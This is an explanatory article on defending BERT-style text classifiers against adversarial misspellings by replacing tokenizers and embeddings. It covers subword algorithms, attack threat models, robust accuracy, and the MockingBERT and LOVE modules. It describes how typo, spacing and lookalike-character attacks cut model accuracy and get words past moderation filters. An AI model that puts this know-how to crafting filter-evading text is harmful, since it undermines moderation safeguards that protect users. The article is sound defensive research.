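# Replacing tokenizers and embeddings to defend language models against adversarial text

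## How does text enter a language model, and how do attackers exploit that step?

A language model is a neural network that computes with numbers, so text has to become a list of vectors first. The tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, and the embedding layer looks up each token's vector in a table. Together they form the model's front end, which is everything between the raw text and the first transformer layer. The layers after it, called downstream layers, combine the vectors and compute an output, such as the next word or a label for the whole text.

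Adversarial text is text altered so that a model mishandles it but a human can still read it. In *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) describe misspellings designed to get words past moderation tools and spam filters, and note that people have little trouble reading a swap such as "cl0sed" for "closed". One family of defences replaces the model's front end (its tokenizer and embeddings) with something more robust and leaves the later layers unchanged or nearly unchanged. Most of the direct evidence on these defences comes from text classifiers from 2019 to 2023, usually built on BERT, a transformer model that Google released in 2018. BERT is small and old by present standards, but Llama, Gemma and GPT-4o also use a tokenizer and an embedding table.

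### From characters to a prediction

*Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020) shows how BERT's tokenizer splits a line from a film review: "that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature". The tokenizer first cuts the text at the spaces, which gives twelve words. Eleven are in its vocabulary, but "communicates" is missing, so it splits that word into "communicate" and "##s", for a total of thirteen tokens. The hash marks show that a piece continues a word.

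Each token has an integer ID that corresponds to a row of the embedding table, a vector of 768 numbers in the base version of BERT. At this stage, "nature" has the same vector regardless of the surrounding words. The downstream layers add context through self-attention, which updates the vector at each position using the vectors at the others. In a sentiment classifier, a final linear layer turns the resulting vector for a marker at the start of the text into scores for "positive" and "negative".

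### Three ways to split a word

Language models usually split text into subword tokens, which keep common words whole and break rare words into pieces. This is a compromise between a vocabulary of whole words, which has no entry for an unfamiliar word, and a vocabulary of single characters, which makes every sequence very long. Most subword tokenizers use one of three algorithms.

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began as a compression method, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words. The algorithm starts with each word of the training text as a string of characters plus an end-of-word mark. It counts adjacent pairs of symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until it reaches a preset number of merges. From a toy dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", it learns to join "r"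 to the end mark, then "l" to "o", then "lo" to "w", then "e" to the word-final "r". To split a new word, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies these merges. It splits "lower", which is not in the dictionary, into "low" and "er".

BERT uses the WordPiece algorithm. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) explains that the tokenizer finds the longest beginning of a word that matches a vocabulary entry, cuts it off, and repeats the process on the remainder. In the paper's example, the vocabulary contains "a", "abcdx", "##b", "##c", "##cdy" and "##dz", so the string "abcdz" becomes "a", "##b", "##c", "##dz". The string "abcz" has no complete split, so the whole word becomes a single unknown-word token, even though the vocabulary covers most of its letters. Older papers may use the name differently, as *MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022) points out that "wordpiece"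 originally meant a BPE-based method.

Unigram works by removal. Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, gives every token a probability and scores a split by the product of the probabilities of its parts:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_M)=\prod_{i=1}^{M}p(x_i)$$

The tokenizer chooses the split with the highest product of token probabilities, which the Viterbi algorithm finds without listing all the candidates. In an invented example, "low" has probability 0.01 and "er" has 0.02, for a product of 0.0002, while "lo" has 0.004 and "wer" has 0.001, for a product of 0.000004. The tokenizer therefore splits "lower" into "low" and "er". Training starts with a vocabulary that is far too large. It estimates the token probabilities, calculates how much the likelihood of the training text would fall without each token, and keeps the most useful tokens (80 percent, say) along with all single characters. It repeats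 these steps until the vocabulary reaches the desired size.

Kudo also shows that the same text can produce different ID sequences. One vocabulary allows at least five splits of "Hello World", and two of them give the sequences [13586, 137, 255] and [320, 7363, 255]. Although a reader would call these the same sentence, the downstream layers treat them as different inputs until the network learns in training that they are equivalent.

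### What one typo does

All three algorithms favour frequent strings, and a misspelling turns a frequent string into a rare one. Kumar and colleagues replaced four letters of the review sentence with their neighbours on the keyboard: "that loves 8ts characters abd communicates something rathee beautiful about human natuee". A human can read this easily, but BERT's tokenizer now produces seventeen tokens instead of thirteen. It splits "natuee" into "nat", "##ue" and "##e", and "rathee" into "rat" and "##hee".

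Splitting "communicates" did no harm, because the vectors for "communicate" and "##s" together roughly capture its meaning. Kumar and colleagues argue that no combination of the three vectors for "natuee" is close to the vector for "nature". BERT represents the first piece of "rathee" with the vector it learned for "rat".

Newer tokenizers behave similarly. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares how several of them split "doctro", a typo for "doctor". GPT-4o's tokenizer gives "doct" and "ro". Llama-3.2's gives "do", "ct" and "ro", so the text now starts with a common verb. ByT5 is the exception because it uses single bytes as tokens. It produces the same six tokens as for "doctor", with the last two swapped, but its sequences are much longer for all text.

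Later layers must use context to repair some of the damage, or every typo would make the model fail, but the repair is incomplete. *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (2022) compared pairs of words that human annotators had rated as the closest synonyms. In BERT's last layer, where context has been fully mixed in, the pairs' average cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) was 0.76, but pairs with a misspelling such as "completly" were among the least similar. *Say Anything but This* (2026) provides less direct evidence for a recent model. It infers from Gemma3-4B's outputs that different ways of splitting the same word into tokens produce vectors too far apart for the model to treat them as equivalent.

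Typos can make a language model less accurate even when nobody chooses them to do harm. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, Kumar and colleagues saw BERT's F1 score (which balances precision and recall) fall from 0.89 to 0.80 with random typos in 5 percent of the characters, and to 0.70 with typos in 10 percent. The score fell even though they had added the same noise to the training data.

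### What attackers may change, and what they may know

A character-level attack alters spelling, spacing or symbols. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical rule for spelling attacks. The attacker may make one edit per word by inserting a lowercase letter, deleting or replacing a character, or swapping two neighbouring characters, but may not change the first or last character. Because each word can be edited independently, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted versions, and an average SST-2 review has about 10^97. A beam search, which keeps only a few promising candidates at each step, explores a tiny part of that space, yet it cut BERT's average accuracy on six language tasks from 86.2 to 6.6 percent.

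BERT's tokenizer, like many others, first splits text at whitespace, so attackers can target spaces as well as spelling. *MockingBERT* (Jezabek and Singh, 2022) uses an attack that can also split long words and join neighbouring ones. Adding these changes to spelling changes lowered undefended BERT's accuracy on SST-2 only slightly, from 42.2 to 38.8 percent. They matter more for a defence that processes each word separately and assumes the word boundaries are correct.

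Attackers can replace letters with symbols that look the same but have different character codes. The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a", for example, can look identical, but a word with the wrong one no longer matches its vocabulary entry. Altıntaş and colleagues include such swaps in their benchmark, along with decorative Unicode lettering such as circled or double-struck characters. The decorative lettering did the most damage of anything they tried, reducing the accuracy of their fourteen models by an average of 53 percent relative to plain questions. The model with the XGLM tokenizer lost only 11 percent, because that tokenizer converts styled characters to plain ones first. However, this conversion also leaves the model unable to represent or write the styled forms.

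A word substitution attack replaces words with near-synonyms, for example "movie" with "film". Both words are common, the tokenizer usually keeps them whole, and both have well-trained vectors, but those vectors lead the classifier to different answers. A better way of splitting words therefore doesn't help against synonyms, and a front-end defence has to change the vectors themselves.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A black-box attacker can only send texts and see the outputs, like a customer of an online service. Jezabek and Singh built a black-box attack that ranks words by how strongly they are associated with one label in a labelled collection of texts. It misspells the highest-ranked words first and keeps whichever misspelling lowers the model's confidence most. With up to 40 words to alter and four tries at each, or at most 160 queries per text, the attack cut BERT's accuracy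 on a sample of 500 film reviews from 88.0 to 26.6 percent. It needs the service to return a confidence score, not just a label.

A white-box attacker also has the weights and can compute gradients, which measure how strongly the model's error responds to each part of the input. *Adv-BERT* (2020) tested BERT against typos on SST, the sentiment collection from which SST-2 derives. BERT scored 92.9 on clean text, 86.1 with one random typo, and 69.0 with one typo where the gradient was largest.

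### Three measures of accuracy

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ a text and $y$ its correct label. Let $B(x)$ be the set of all versions of $x$ that the rules permit, with $x$ itself among them, and let an attack $a$ pick one version $a(x)$ from that set. The expression $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over test examples. Jones and colleagues then define three quantities, the first of which they call standard accuracy:

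$$\text{clean accuracy}=\mathbb{E}\;\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

$$\text{attack accuracy}=\mathbb{E}\;\mathbf{1}[f(a(x))=y]$$

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\mathbb{E}\;\min_{\tilde{x}\in B(x)}\mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x})=y]$$

The minimum in the last line means that an example counts as correct only if the model gets every permitted version right. An attack tests only some of those versions and may miss one that the model gets wrong, so attack accuracy is never lower than robust accuracy and may be much higher.

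An invented example shows how this makes a defence look stronger than it is. A classifier correctly labels three clean sentences. The attacker may make one typo in each but, to save queries, tries only the word that most affected the undefended model's prediction.

| Sentence | Word the attack tries | Typo that fools the undefended model | Typo that fools the defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| a delightful film | delightful | delihgtful | delihgtful |
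| the plot drags | plot | polt | dargs |
| warm and funny | funny | none | none |

Against the undefended model, the attack finds both weak points, so attack accuracy is 1/3. Against the defended model, it finds only the first, so attack accuracy rises to 2/3, but robust accuracy is 1/3 in both cases. The defence has moved a weakness from "plot" to "drags" without removing it, and an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, would soon target that word.

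The *Adv-BERT* experiments show the same slack. The gradient-guided attack never brings the score below 53.0, however many typos it adds, while ten random typos bring it down to 39.3. Reporting only the better-informed gradient attack would overstate BERT's robustness to ten typos by more than 13 points, and 39.3 is itself only an upper bound. For most systems nobody can compute the true value, because $B(x)$ is too large to search, but Jones and colleagues designed their defence to make exact computation possible.

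### Why the front end is a natural place for a defence

The best-known alternative is adversarial training. The developer generates altered texts that the current model gets wrong, adds them to the training data with their correct labels, and updates the weights of the whole network. Jones and colleagues note that every task needs its own computationally intensive round of training, even if the typos are the same, and that a model trained against one attack remains vulnerable to a stronger one. They tested a less intensive version by training BERT on four randomly misspelt copies of each example. Average accuracy under attack rose from 6.6 to only 12.2 percent, and accuracy on clean text fell from 86.2 to 83.1 percent. Random typos are less effective for training than typos chosen to cause errors, so this test may understate what adversarial training can do. However, Jones and colleagues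 cite earlier findings that adversarial training with black-box attacks gains little over training on random misspellings.

Image classifiers face a stronger attack called projected gradient descent. It computes which way to nudge each pixel to increase the model's error, takes a small step, keeps the picture within the permitted limits, and repeats. This relies on the altered picture having the same number of pixels as the original. With subword tokens, a typo can change the number of vectors. "Nature" enters BERT as one vector of 768 numbers and "natuee" as three, and nudging one vector cannot turn it into three. An attacker can still use gradients to find the word most worth misspelling, as in *Adv-BERT*, but then has to try out actual typos.

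A defence in the front end acts before the rest of the network processes the pieces of "natuee". It can also serve many tasks. Jones and colleagues argue for a reusable component of this kind, built once and used across tasks as word vectors are. Increasing model size alone may not be an adequate substitute. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained Llama-style models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with the same tokenizer, the average relative loss of accuracy on altered text was 26, 26 and 22 percent. Typos and similar noise did not follow this flat trend, so the result supports typo defences less strongly than the averages suggest.

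The tokenizer and the embedding table depend on each other, which limits how freely either can be replaced. Kumar and colleagues replaced WordPiece with two other tokenizers but kept BERT's embedding table. Many of the new units had no row in that table, so they became unknown-word tokens. On clean text in a sentence-similarity task, the correlation with human scores fell from 0.89 to 0.69 with one tokenizer and 0.73 with the other. A new front end must produce vectors that the downstream layers can use, or those layers must change too.

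"Keeping" the downstream layers can mean three things. The first is freezing their weights. Jezabek and Singh take a BERT classifier already trained for its task on clean text, replace its tokenizer and embedding layer with a new module that outputs vectors of the same size, and leave the rest unchanged. Any change in accuracy is then due to the new module.

In the second grade, the architecture stays the same and the weights are retrained on the new input. The defence of Jones and colleagues replaces many words with a stand-in shared by similarly spelt words, and BERT needs fine-tuning on this altered English for each task. The front end can be reused but the classifiers behind it cannot, and some of the gain or loss may come from the retraining. *Imputing Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings with LOVE Makes Language Models Robust with Little Cost* (Chen, Varoquaux and Suchanek, 2022) presents a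 module that computes vectors for unseen words from their spelling and works with BERT in "plug-and-play fashion". That phrase describes how the module attaches, but the grade depends on whether BERT's own weights change afterwards.

In the third grade, developers keep only the design of the downstream layers and train a new model from scratch around the new front end. This is the most expensive route, and its results are the hardest to interpret because two such models normally differ in their training data and in many other ways. To address this, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models with the same architecture, data sources and starting values but different tokenizers. Each model had about a billion parameters and was trained on roughly 100 billion tokens.

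## Can a learned module imitate the original embeddings?

To keep a trained classifier frozen, a developer must feed it the kind of vectors it already uses. One way to get these from misspelled text is to train a separate network to read the characters and reproduce the vectors the original front end would have given for the correct spelling. Jezabek and Singh's MockingBERT does this for BERT and its variant RoBERTa. The idea is older than BERT, and its inventors mainly wanted vectors for rare words.

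### Guessing a word's vector from its spelling

Before subword tokenizers became standard, many language systems used a table with one vector per whole word, so a word outside the table had no vector of its own. Pinter, Guthrie and Eisenstein (2017), in *Mimicking Word Embeddings using Subword RNNs*, treated the table itself as training data. Their model, MIMICK, reads a word's characters with an LSTM, a network that goes through a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. One LSTM reads forwards and another backwards (together they form a bidirectional LSTM), and a small network turns their final states into a vector. If $e_w$ is the table's vector for the word $w$ and $f(w)$ is the model's prediction, training minimises the squared distance between them:

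$$\lVert f(w)-e_w\rVert_2^2$$

MIMICK is trained on the 100,000 most frequent words in a language. It can then produce a vector for any string of letters, without the text used to build the original embedding table.

Pinter and colleagues list "robustness to typos" among MIMICK's properties, based on which table entries lie closest to a misspelled word. This seems generous, because the nearest neighbours they report don't include the intended word. Those of "corssing" were "slicing", "swaying", "pounding" and "grasping", and those of "developiong" were "compromising", "inflating", "shrinking" and "straining". MIMICK had learned that these strings look like verbs ending in "-ing". That may be enough for labelling parts of speech, their main application, but sentiment classification depends on which verb was meant. MIMICK's vectors were only loose imitations even for words in its own training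 table. On RareWord, which tests how well vectors match human judgements of similarity between uncommon words, the original vectors scored 40.8 for the pairs they covered and MIMICK's scored 17.9.

Spelling is a poor guide to meaning. Stratos (2017), in *Reconstruction of Word Embeddings from Sub-Word Parameters*, attempted a similar reconstruction and gives "fox" as an example of a word whose meaning follows no common pattern of word formation. A module therefore has to memorise much of its vocabulary, which takes parameters. Zhao, Mudgal and Liang (2018), in *Generalizing Word Embeddings using Bag of Subwords*, gave their model far more of them. It stores a vector $v_s$ for every substring of three to six characters and averages over the set $S_w$ of substrings in a word, including marks for its beginning and end:

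$$f(w)=\frac{1}{|S_w|}\sum_{s\in S_w}v_s$$

They fitted these vectors using the same squared distance. They measured a RareWord score of 36 for their model and 14 for MIMICK, which is below the 18 they got by counting the edits between two spellings. Their model took up 238 megabytes, compared with 649 kilobytes for MIMICK.

Averaging substrings also gives some tolerance of typos. "Nature", with its two end marks, has eighteen such substrings, and "natuee" keeps six of them. Its other twelve contain the typo and shift the average. A later model, *PBoS* (2020), tries to reduce the influence of irrelevant substrings by considering how the word is likely to divide into parts. *Attentive Mimicking* (Schick and Schütze, 2019) also uses sentences in which the word occurs, giving more weight to the most informative ones.

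BERT has vectors for tokens, and most rare words consist of several tokens, so there is no single vector to imitate. Schick and Schütze (2019), in *Rare Words*, constructed one. Their one-token approximation takes a word's pieces out of a sentence, puts a single vector $v$ in their place, and adjusts $v$ by gradient descent until the surrounding words look as they did before. If $h_i^l$ is BERT's representation of surrounding word $i$ at layer $l$, the search is for

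$$\arg\min_{v}\sum_{\text{contexts}}\;\sum_{l}\sum_{i}\lVert h_i^l(\text{pieces})-h_i^l(v)\rVert_2^2$$

BERT did almost as well with these single vectors as with the original pieces, which suggests that its later layers can use vectors from outside its embedding table.

Schick and Schütze then trained their mimicking model on these targets and asked BERT to complete sentences such as "'resigntaion' is a misspelling of ...". BERT's tokenizer splits the word into "resign", "tai" and "on", and the model's top guesses were "king", "john", "son" and "death". With the imitated vector, the top guesses were "resignation", "resign", "resigned" and "resigning". Across the misspellings in the test, the mean reciprocal rank (1 if the right word always comes first, 0.5 if it always comes second) rose from 0.020 to 0.254. The typos were random, not chosen by an attacker. The imitated vectors did worse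 than BERT's own on frequent words in two of the three kinds of question, so Schick and Schütze suggest using them only for rare words.

### MockingBERT step by step

Jezabek and Singh's module replaces both the tokenizer and the embedding vectors. It takes the whole text as one string of characters, including spaces, and determines where each token ends. One of their adversarially altered film reviews contains the phrase "defini tely rates". BERT's tokenizer cannot rejoin "defini" and "tely" because it splits text at spaces first. MockingBERT processes the phrase as follows.

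1. It converts the text to lower case and looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each of the 17 characters, counting both spaces.
2. Three bidirectional LSTM layers, each with a hidden size of 768, pass over the sequence. The result at each character depends on everything before and after it.
3. Two output layers work side by side at every character. One gives a score between 0 and 1 for whether a token ends there. The other proposes a token vector of 768 numbers, the size that BERT expects.
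4. The module keeps the proposed vector wherever the score is at least 0.5 and discards the others. If training has succeeded, only the "y" and the final "s" pass, leaving two vectors close to BERT's own for "definitely" and "rates".
5. It adds BERT's fixed vectors for the start and end of a text and hands all four to the classifier, whose weights stay as they were.

The classifier would have received the same number of vectors from "definitely rates", since both words are common enough to be single tokens. The module has undone the changes in both spelling and sequence length.

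No human has to label the training data, because BERT's own front end supplies the answers. Jezabek and Singh ran 64,000 sentences from BookCorpus, a collection of books, through BERT's tokenizer and embedding table and recorded where each token ended and which vector it had. They then altered some of the sentences by adding or deleting a character, swapping two neighbours, putting a space inside a long word or removing the space between two words. The target vectors stayed those of the clean sentence, while the end marks moved with the letters. For "communicates", which BERT splits in two, the rules work out like this:

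| Alteration | Altered text | Characters marked as token ends | Target vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | communicates | e, s | communicate, ##s |
| delete the "e" | communicats | t, s | communicate, ##s |
| delete the final "s" | communicate | e | communicate |
| insert a space | commu nicates | e, s | communicate, ##s |
| remove a space | humannature | the n that ends "human", final e | human, nature |

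When a deletion removes a marked character, the mark moves to the character before it. In the third row, that character already has a mark, so the training program drops the vector for "##s". Jezabek and Singh considered this case too rare to justify a more complicated rule.

For a text of $n$ characters, let $b_t$ be 1 if a token ends at character $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat b_t$ be the module's score. Let $T$ be the set of characters where tokens end, $e_t$ the target vector at such a character and $\hat e_t$ the proposed one. Jezabek and Singh describe their loss in words, and it amounts to

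$$L=\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(\hat b_t-b_t)^2+\frac{\beta}{768\,|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\lVert \hat e_t-e_t\rVert_2^2$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ bring the two parts to the same magnitude, so that the module doesn't learn to split text well at the expense of the vectors, or the reverse.

### Why a frozen network can use the copies

Write the classifier as $f(x)=g(E(x))$, where $E$ is the original front end and $g$ stands for all the downstream layers. Let $x$ be a clean text, $\tilde x$ a misspelled version and $M$ the new module. The downstream layers have no access to the letters, so if the module manages

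$$M(\tilde x)=E(x)$$

then $g(M(\tilde x))=g(E(x))$, and the classifier gives the misspelled text exactly the answer it gives the clean one. That holds for any $g$, which is why the later layers need no retraining. It also means that even a perfect module inherits every mistake the classifier makes on clean text.

A real module only approximates the original embeddings. Because $g$ is continuous, sufficiently small errors in the vectors will not change the label (exact ties aside), but how small they have to be depends on the text and the classifier. Small errors in splitting the text can have larger effects. If the score at the end of "definitely" drops from 0.51 to 0.49, the module discards that word's vector and every later vector shifts one position earlier.

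Larger models also seem able to use vectors that were never in their embedding tables. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that language models internally merge the pieces of a familiar multi-token word into a single vector. The experimenters converted such vectors into new vocabulary entries and added them to Llama2-7B without changing its existing weights. The model could use the new entries and kept its overall performance.

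*Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) converts Olmo 3 7B, a language model with an ordinary subword tokenizer, into one that reads bytes. Its first training stage resembles MockingBERT, in that it freezes the main network and trains a small encoder to stand in for the embedding table. It also trains a boundary predictor to learn where the old tokenizer would have ended each token. The predictor looks one byte ahead because a token's ending depends on what comes next. For example, "Wor" is a complete token in "Wor!" but not in "World!". With the extra byte, the predictor quickly exceeded 99 percent accuracy.

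H-Net, an earlier byte-level model from *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), also learned from an existing subword model, using a loss that compared the new vectors directly with the old ones, as MockingBERT's does. Minixhofer and colleagues instead passed both sets of vectors through the first four layers of the frozen network and minimised the distance between the results, which worked substantially better. They reason that two vectors can be close at the input and still have different effects in later layers, so a module should learn which differences matter to the layers that will use them. The same change could probably improve MockingBERT, but it would require running part of BERT during training.

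Bolmo, however, does not defend against typos. In the first stage of training, its encoder learns to copy the old front end's output for the text as written. For a misspelled word, that output is the vectors of the fragments the tokenizer splits it into, so a faithful copy is just as vulnerable to typos. MockingBERT can do better only because its training pairs misspelled text with the vectors of clean text. Bolmo also doesn't keep the main model frozen, since Minixhofer and colleagues train the whole network in the second stage.

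### How much the misspelled training data matters

Jezabek and Singh tested this on IMDb, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, by training versions of the module with and without altered text. The attack misspells up to ten words per review, and a second form can also add and remove spaces. All figures are percentages of 500 test reviews.

| Front end | Alterations in training | Clean accuracy | Under spelling attack | Under spelling and space attack |
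|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's own | none | 88.0 | 60.6 | 58.6 |
| BERT's own | spelling and spaces | 88.4 | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| MockingBERT, generic targets | none | 86.4 | 56.4 | 53.6 |
| MockingBERT, generic targets | spelling only | 87.2 | 74.4 | 60.2 |
| MockingBERT, generic targets | spelling and spaces | 86.8 | 70.6 | 69.0 |
| MockingBERT, fine-tuned targets | none | 86.4 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| MockingBERT, fine-tuned targets | spelling only | 86.4 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
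| MockingBERT, fine-tuned targets | spelling and spaces | 86.4 | 69.8 | 68.6 |

When trained only on unaltered text, the module performs slightly worse than the front end it imitates, on clean reviews and under both attacks, as one would expect of an imperfect copy. Reading characters instead of subword tokens evidently doesn't make the model robust by itself. With generic targets, adding misspellings to the training data raises accuracy under the spelling attack by 18 points, to 74.4 percent.

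To handle changes in spacing, the module needs training examples that include them. When trained only on misspellings, its accuracy drops from 74.4 percent under the spelling attack to 60.2 percent when the attacker may also split and join words. Adding split and joined words to the training raises accuracy under the combined attack to 69.0 percent but lowers it under the spelling attack to 70.6 percent. With 500 reviews, each of these percentages has a standard error of about two points. The gain of 8.8 points is therefore fairly reliable, but the loss of 3.8 could be partly chance, although the version with fine-tuned targets shows much the same pattern.

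To compare models whose clean accuracy differs, *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* uses a robustness score, which subtracts the accuracy of guessing and then asks what share of the clean performance survives. Its test has four possible answers, so guessing gives 25 percent. With 50 percent for a choice between two labels, the formula for IMDb becomes

$$100\times\frac{\text{attack accuracy}-50}{\text{clean accuracy}-50}$$

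Under the attack that includes spaces, undefended BERT keeps 23 percent of its advantage over guessing. The generic module trained on both kinds of change keeps 52 percent, which is a large improvement but still a loss of nearly half.

Fine-tuning BERT on the same kinds of altered text raised its accuracy on clean reviews slightly, to 88.4 percent, but lowered its accuracy under the spelling attack from 60.6 to 53.6 percent. Jezabek and Singh suggest that noisy training teaches the classifier to use several redundant signals, which would explain the gain on clean reviews but hardly the loss under attack. A plausible reason for the difference from MockingBERT is that fine-tuning provides less guidance. Each misspelled review comes with a single label, from which BERT has to learn which broken pieces stand for which words, whereas MockingBERT is given the correct 768 numbers for nearly every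 token during training.

The module was trained on the same kinds of edits that the attacker makes: adding, deleting and swapping characters, and splitting and joining words. The table therefore shows how well the module handles new examples of familiar edits. It doesn't cover replaced letters, such as "natuee" for "nature", or Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. A character missing from the training text has no usefully trained vector, so lookalike symbols could well get past the defense until a developer adds them to the training data.

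"Generic targets" in the table are the embeddings of BERT as published. "Fine-tuned targets" come from the classifier that the module will serve, whose embedding table changed during training on film reviews. On IMDb the two differ by two points or less in every comparison, which is within the noise, and over five datasets Jezabek and Singh found the generic version slightly ahead. This is surprising, since the downstream layers learned to use exactly the fine-tuned embeddings, but fine-tuning with a small learning rate, as they did, probably changes the embedding table very little. If the result holds more widely, one module could serve every classifier derived from the same BERT, though Jezabek and Singh call for tests on a wider range of tasks before relying on that.

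### Misspellings without a single right answer

Another of the attacked reviews speaks of villains "you can't help but loe to hate". Deleting one letter from "love" gives "loe", but so does deleting one from "lose" or "lone". Training with squared error has a specific consequence here. When the same input can have several correct outputs, the prediction with the lowest expected error is their average, weighted by probability:

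$$\hat e=\sum_{w}P(w\mid\text{text})\,e_w$$

If the evidence makes "love" 80 percent likely and "lose" 20 percent, the ideal module outputs 0.8 times the vector for "love" plus 0.2 times the vector for "lose". Jezabek and Singh see preserving this ambiguity as an advantage over spelling correctors, which must choose one word and may lose information. That is fair as long as the downstream layers can use the blend, but BERT was not trained on such mixtures, and an average of two unrelated vectors may resemble neither. The LSTM layers process all of the surrounding text, which helps narrow the choice. For example, "to hate" makes "love" much more likely.

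Typos that are themselves words are harder to handle. Swapping two letters turns "from" into "form", and the module's training data contains "form" both as a correct word and as a damaged "from". The correct uses are far more common, so the module will usually output the vector for "form" and leave an attacker's typo uncorrected. Making the module change "form" to "from" more often would undo more of these typos but would also corrupt correct uses of "form". The module also offers no protection against word substitution attacks, because a good imitation of BERT will output BERT's vector for the synonym.

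### Replacing only the unfamiliar words

Even a good imitation produces slightly wrong vectors for words that the original table already handles well. Chen and colleagues' module, LOVE, avoids these errors by keeping the original vectors for familiar words and predicting vectors only for the rest. It can work with BERT or with FastText, a large table of static word vectors.

At each training step, LOVE's program takes a word from the vocabulary, such as "misspelling", and usually alters it, for example by dropping an "s". The module then computes a vector from the spelling alone. It receives both the characters and the subword pieces because each makes up for a weakness of the other. WordPiece splits "misspelling" into the useful units "miss", "##pel" and "##ling", but swapping two letters can turn them into "mi", "##sp", "##sell" and "##ing", while the characters change much less. A position-based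 attention layer then combines neighbouring units, and a self-attention layer combines distant ones, such as a prefix and a suffix.

Earlier imitators mostly used squared distance, which pulls a prediction towards its target but does nothing to keep it away from similarly spelt words with other meanings. LOVE uses a contrastive loss. Let $u$ be the vector it computes for the altered word, $u^+$ the original vector of the correct word and each $u^-$ the vector of some other word in the same training batch. With $\text{sim}$ for cosine similarity and $\tau=0.07$,

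$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(u,u^+)/\tau}}{e^{\,\text{sim}(u,u^+)/\tau}+\sum_{u^-}e^{\,\text{sim}(u,u^-)/\tau}}$$

Because $\tau$ is small, the loss comes mostly from wrong words whose similarity is close to the right word's. Suppose the similarity to the right word is 0.80 and there is only one wrong word. The loss is about 0.01 if the similarity to the wrong word is 0.50, and about 0.40 if it is 0.75. Chen and colleagues therefore add three "hard negatives" to each batch, which are words with a similar spelling but a different meaning, such as "dispelling" for "misspelling".

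During training, the program misspells a word in only 28 percent of cases, with swaps, deletions, insertions and replacements with a neighbouring key at 7 percent each. It substitutes a synonym in 36 percent of cases and leaves the word unchanged in the other 36 percent. With FastText's vectors as targets, the contrastive loss gave 81.4 percent accuracy on SST-2 and squared error gave 76.0. Leaving out the hard negatives reduced the contrastive loss's accuracy to 78.6, and leaving out the alterations as well reduced it to 78.2. These accuracies are on clean sentences, where training on misspellings should matter little, so the small effect of leaving out the alterations doesn't contradict the MockingBERT results.

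LOVE has about 6.5 million parameters, compared with 969 million for FastText. The version for BERT has 16 million because BERT's vectors are longer, but BERT-base itself has about 110 million. When paired with FastText, LOVE supplies vectors for any words missing from FastText's table. BERT can build nearly any word from pieces in its vocabulary, so Chen and colleagues count a word as unfamiliar if the tokenizer splits it. They replace the vectors of its pieces with a single vector from LOVE before the first attention layer.

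Removing the broken pieces is important. In a test on SST-2, one typo per sentence lowered BERT's accuracy from 91.5 to 77.2 percent. Adding LOVE's vector to the vectors of the broken pieces left accuracy at 77.2 percent, while replacing them with LOVE's vector raised it to 81.4 percent. The misleading pieces apparently do harm that extra information can't offset. Even replacement recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy.

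In a larger test, Chen and colleagues simulated the errors of text-scanning software at increasing rates. The CoNLL-03 figures are F1 scores for finding the names of people, places and organisations in news text, and the SST-2 figures are accuracies.

| Typo probability | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, FastText | 82.3 | 68.2 | 59.8 | 56.7 | 57.8 | 60.3 |
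| SST-2, FastText with LOVE | 82.1 | 79.8 | 74.9 | 74.2 | 68.8 | 67.2 |
| SST-2, BERT | 91.5 | 88.2 | 78.9 | 74.7 | 69.0 | 60.1 |
| SST-2, BERT with LOVE | 91.5 | 88.3 | 83.7 | 77.4 | 72.7 | 63.3 |
| CoNLL-03, BERT | 91.2 | 89.8 | 86.2 | 83.4 | 79.9 | 76.5 |
| CoNLL-03, BERT with LOVE | 89.9 | 88.3 | 86.1 | 84.3 | 80.8 | 78.3 |

FastText benefits most, gaining 17.5 points on SST-2 when half the words are at risk. BERT has less to gain because it can already extract some information from broken pieces. On CoNLL-03, LOVE makes BERT worse on clean text and at low rates of typos. It helps only at rates of 50 percent or more, which is more damage than most real text contains. Chen and colleagues say their method improves robustness without hampering the original models, but that isn't quite right for names. Many names are rare words that BERT splits, so LOVE replaces their vectors even when they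 are spelled correctly. LOVE also converts words to lower case, which removes capital letters, a strong clue that a word is a name.

These typos are all random rather than chosen to fool the classifier, so the results are weaker evidence of security than MockingBERT's accuracy under attack. A deliberate attacker could also exploit LOVE's design. Changing "a dull film" to "a doll film" produces a word that is in BERT's vocabulary as a whole word, so LOVE doesn't process it. Because LOVE handles one word at a time, it treats "defini tely" as two unfamiliar words and gives each its own vector.

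Chen and colleagues also tested a much simpler alternative to imitation, which gives each corrupted word the FastText vector of its nearest neighbour by spelling among 20,000 known words. With 70 percent of words corrupted, this lookup beat a version of LOVE that supplied all the vectors, winning on three of four datasets. On CoNLL-03, for example, the lookup scored 76.2 and LOVE scored 69.7. However, the lookup took 380 seconds per 10,000 words, compared with 0.9 seconds for LOVE.

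## Can many spellings be mapped to one form?

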